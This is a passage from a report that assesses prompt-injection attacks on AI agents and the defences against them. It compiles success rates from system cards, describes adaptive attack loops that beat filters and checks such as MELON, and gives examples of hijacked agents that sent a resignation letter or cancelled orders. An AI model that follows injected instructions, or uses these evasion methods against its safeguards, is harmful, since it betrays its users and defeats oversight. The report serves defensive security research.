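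Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It would make duplicate reports, which earn researchers nothing, useful as evidence. The estimate would be too low if both groups used similar AI tools, because they would keep finding the same easy flaws and missing the same difficult ones. The method works better for counting routes out of a product than for counting injections, which are unlimited in number. None of the programme figures above includes the overlap.

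### Success rates in the developers' tests

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, provide more direct measurements of attacks. The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and from Anthropic's cards, as the news sites VentureBeat and The Decoder reported them. Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks from its public contests.

| Model | Attack and conditions | Success rate |
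|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent using a computer through its screen, one try, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| | By the 200th try, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| | By the 200th try, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, adaptive attacker, 129 environments, safeguards off | 31.5% |
| | The same, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 tries | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
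| | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 tries | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark, 1,810 attacks, 15 tries | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same, safeguards on | 8.5% |

Both developers' newer models did much better than their predecessors on attacks that people outside the companies had written. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, which has two versions called Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes it as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark. An older Gray Swan test shows how recent this progress is. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That test used different attacks, so its results can't be compared with the newer scores to calculate a rate of improvement.

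Extra tries help an attacker less than they would if each try were independent. With independent tries and a 17.8% chance of success on each, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 200 tries, but about a fifth of the attacks on Opus 4.6 still failed. Attacks seem to have failed every time on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. The product also matters. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against the same model in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards.

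The software around the model made a large difference to Opus 4.8, but it hasn't always done so. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 tries in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The model was the same throughout, so the improved safeguards must account for the drop from 7.6% to 1.4%. The surrounding software is the part of a product that engineers can most readily change after an outside report.

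#### Why the figures flatter the products

A result of zero in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind, at 95% confidence. Real websites also contain situations that no test designer thought of. In August 2026, a month after Anthropic published that result, Zahn reported that a single email had hijacked five AI browsers, including Claude's. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the browser may have been running another model, but it would be unwise to treat the zero as proof that the browser is immune.

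One model can also do well in one test and badly in another. OpenAI reports that resistance to its own automated indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the previous model, presumably GPT-5.6 Sol, failed less than 4% of the time. In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. Astra never followed them, though it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

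Progress has not been steady either. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding attacks, and that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for resisting known attacks on connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. That is a rise in failures from 0.2% to 3.7%. Customers can therefore become easier to attack when their vendor switches to a newer model.

The Gray Swan scores also need some caution, because the benchmark consists of attacks that people had already written. OpenAI receives the contest attacks on its own models, and it doesn't say in its card whether Astra trained on any of the benchmark's attacks. It also says there that Astra was tested with safeguards enabled but doesn't say the same of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the safeguards may account for some of the improvement.

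### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to distrust tests with old attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting its methods to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the team got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

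Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In the version they used most against agents, a language model rewrote earlier attempts and a second model scored each result from 1 to 10. These scores give the attacker something to work with before any attempt succeeds, which a plain record of success or failure would not. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

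The defences fell into four families, and none of them held:

- **Prompting** marks outside text as data, or repeats the user's request after it. The search beat two such defences over 95% of the time.
- **Training on known attacks** had brought one model's failure rate down to 2% on a standard test. The search raised it to 96%.
- **Filters** look for injections before or after the model runs. Three of the four let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.
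- **Hidden checks** rely on something the attacker doesn't know. One, called MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that still occur. An attacker who knew of this told the agent to ignore the injection if it was only summarising a file, and succeeded 95% of the time.

These headline rates show whether a determined attacker can win, but not how much effort it took. This table gives the study's detailed results on effort for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing injections. The median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

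| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a standard attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Marking outside text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
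| PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The two prompting defences added almost nothing to the effort an attack required. PIGuard made the attacker's work about three and a half times longer and stopped it in 29% of cases, but it also cut the amount of ordinary work the agent could do by about half. Even 46 queries would take an automated attacker little time. Changing the model helped about as much as adding a good filter. With no defence, the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries.

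#### The human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, and could compare people with the search on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because the search ran once on each scenario while up to several hundred people tried it. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

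The contest also shows that a defence can be useful even if some attacks get past it. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% with MELON, so the average number of submissions per success rose from about 9 to 250. But on GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4% with MELON. Some other defences coincided with much higher success rates, probably because contestants put different amounts of skill and effort into different challenges.

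#### What the study leaves open

The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. They also let the search use feedback, such as a filter's confidence score, that a stranger emailing Maria would lack. A real attacker with one email and no view of the result would do worse.

The study left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the study's attacks were guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an assistant that has to read a message before it knows what to do next can't plan everything in advance. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or a filter to recognise attacks, but it isn't evidence against rules enforced in ordinary code.

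Testing has improved since. Anthropic now reports results against attackers that adapt, and OpenAI has built such attackers into training. Nasr and colleagues had noted that, in earlier fields, training against attacks worked only when the attacks were optimised during training, and only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's newer models give some idea of how well that approach works.

### Automated attackers inside the companies

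OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on the injected text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tests it again several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

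In one example, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. The company trained the browser's model against the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. The post gives no success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

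OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor, also called GPT-Red, an attacker that the company trained together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of attack. OpenAI then used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

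One early discovery was an attack that plants a false entry in the record of a model's reasoning. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 0.05% failure rate that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol covers only direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, as the one on Maria did.

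The results for Astra fit the warning that this kind of training protects best against the attacks a model has trained on. Failures fell about eighteenfold on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but only about threefold on attacks from Gray Swan's contests. The tests count attempts differently, so the comparison is only approximate. People outside the company were still finding wordings that GPT-Red's training had not covered.

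#### Do they replace outsiders?

In a copy of Gray Swan's contest environment, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A few months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than their automated search. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than that search, since OpenAI put as much computing power into it as into some of its largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side had, which could account for part of the gap. Still, a developer with GPT-Red probably has less need for a crowd of human attackers to write injections in a setting that engineers have already built.

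OpenAI concedes that it still needs human testers for attacks spread over several turns of conversation and attacks hidden in images, according to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPT-Red as a way to augment human testers, and OpenAI says it will keep using outside testers alongside it.

GPT-Red also works within limits set by its designers, who specify for each scenario what it can control, such as part of a web page, and what counts as a success. Rehberger's attack on Claude depended on noticing that a list of approved addresses included one that accepted uploads to any customer's account. An automated attacker told only to write a persuasive document might never consider who owns the account receiving the upload. Hacktron's route into OpenAI began on a help forum outside the bounty's scope. Developers could let an automated attacker search more widely,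 but they would first have to think of the places where it should look.

In one case, OpenAI used GPT-Red on another company's product, much as an outside researcher would. The target was an agent made by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real machine's agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

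Automated attackers may also make outside reports more valuable. A developer can use one to turn a single reported injection into thousands of variants, train the model against some of them, and test it on the rest. This answers developers' earlier objection that reports about a model's behaviour gave engineers nothing to fix. OpenAI plans to add techniques it sees real attackers use to its training loop, and it could do the same with techniques that researchers report.

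### Who deserves credit for the improvement?

Outside research has most clearly helped by prompting fixes to particular products. Anthropic credits a third-party disclosure for the check that stopped Cowork's uploads, and within a business day OpenAI blocked the attack chain CAISI had reported. These fixes made specific thefts harder, regardless of how often attacks on the models succeed in general.

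Outsiders also help developers measure how well their models resist attacks. After automated tests of Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran a one-week bounty in which people tried to break the model live, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic lists a similar live bounty among the tests for Claude Sonnet 5. Gray Swan's contests supplied the attacks for the benchmark that both companies now report. A developer that tested only against its own attacker would have measured the eighteenfold improvement in Astra but not the smaller one.

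The evidence suggests that the models themselves have become harder to attack mostly because of work inside the companies. OpenAI attributes its gains to adversarial training, and an internal discovery prompted its Atlas update. Contest attacks may also have contributed to training, but neither company's published figures show how much.

### What ordinary software can teach

Research on conventional software gives disclosure better support. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the public learned of them. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is more persuasive than Project Zero's record of fixes within 90 days, which has no comparison group.

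The evidence on bounties concerns value for money. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of the bounty programmes for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Each programme cost a little under $600,000 over that period. Outsiders' reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security notices and 24% of those in Firefox's, and both programmes were good value compared with hiring full-time researchers. The study shows that bounties find many real flaws cheaply, but not how many flaws remained or whether attackers had to work harder afterwards.

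The finding about speed should also apply to the parts of an agent that work like ordinary software. An engineer can remove an address from an approved list in an afternoon, and the threat of publication gives the company a reason to do it soon. But nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely, so disclosure can't make a complete fix arrive sooner.

Whether bounties reduce the number of flaws depends on whether the flaws are finite. An unchanging piece of software has a finite number of bugs, so removing one leaves fewer for attackers to find, unless updates add more. An agent also has a finite number of outbound routes, but changes to its connectors can add new ones. An injection can be worded in endless ways, so reports of these wordings improve security lastingly only if the developer can use them to improve a whole class of defences.

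### The missing comparison

The best evidence would come from comparing similar agents with and without an outside programme, attacked by the same people on the same budget. The policies that Piao and colleagues collected don't allow this comparison. Model developers were far more likely to have a reporting channel than makers of data science platforms, but they also have more money, larger security teams and more attackers. Their products might therefore be safer mostly for other reasons, or they might suffer more thefts because they are more attractive targets.

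Comparing one company before and after it changes its programme can also mislead, because other things change at the same time. Anthropic opened a paid public bounty in May 2026, and GitHub cut its public payments in July. Over the same months, both companies' products gained new models and features, and attackers gained better tools, which makes either change hard to use as a natural experiment. At curl, for example, reports rose after it stopped paying, because AI had made flaws easier to find.

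A developer with many products could run a fair trial by choosing half of a group of similar agents at random and opening a bounty for those first. A separate team, unaware of which agents were covered, would attack all of them at the start and again six months later. The team would record how many tries each working attack took, what data it could reach, and how long each flaw stayed open. Researchers might find flaws that also affect the agents without a bounty. The developer should fix those too, but the trial would then understate the programme's benefit.

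Cheaper tests could build on work developers already do. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI takes half the prompts from an automated attacker that it kept out of training, to see whether the model also resists unfamiliar attacks. It could apply the same idea to outside reports by training two copies of a small model, one with researchers' attacks and one without, and testing both on attacks reported later. For repairs to ordinary code, engineers could use a test environment to switch off every protection that an outside report had prompted and count how many more attacks got through. Both tests would cost far less than a new model, and a developer could publish the results without revealing a working attack.
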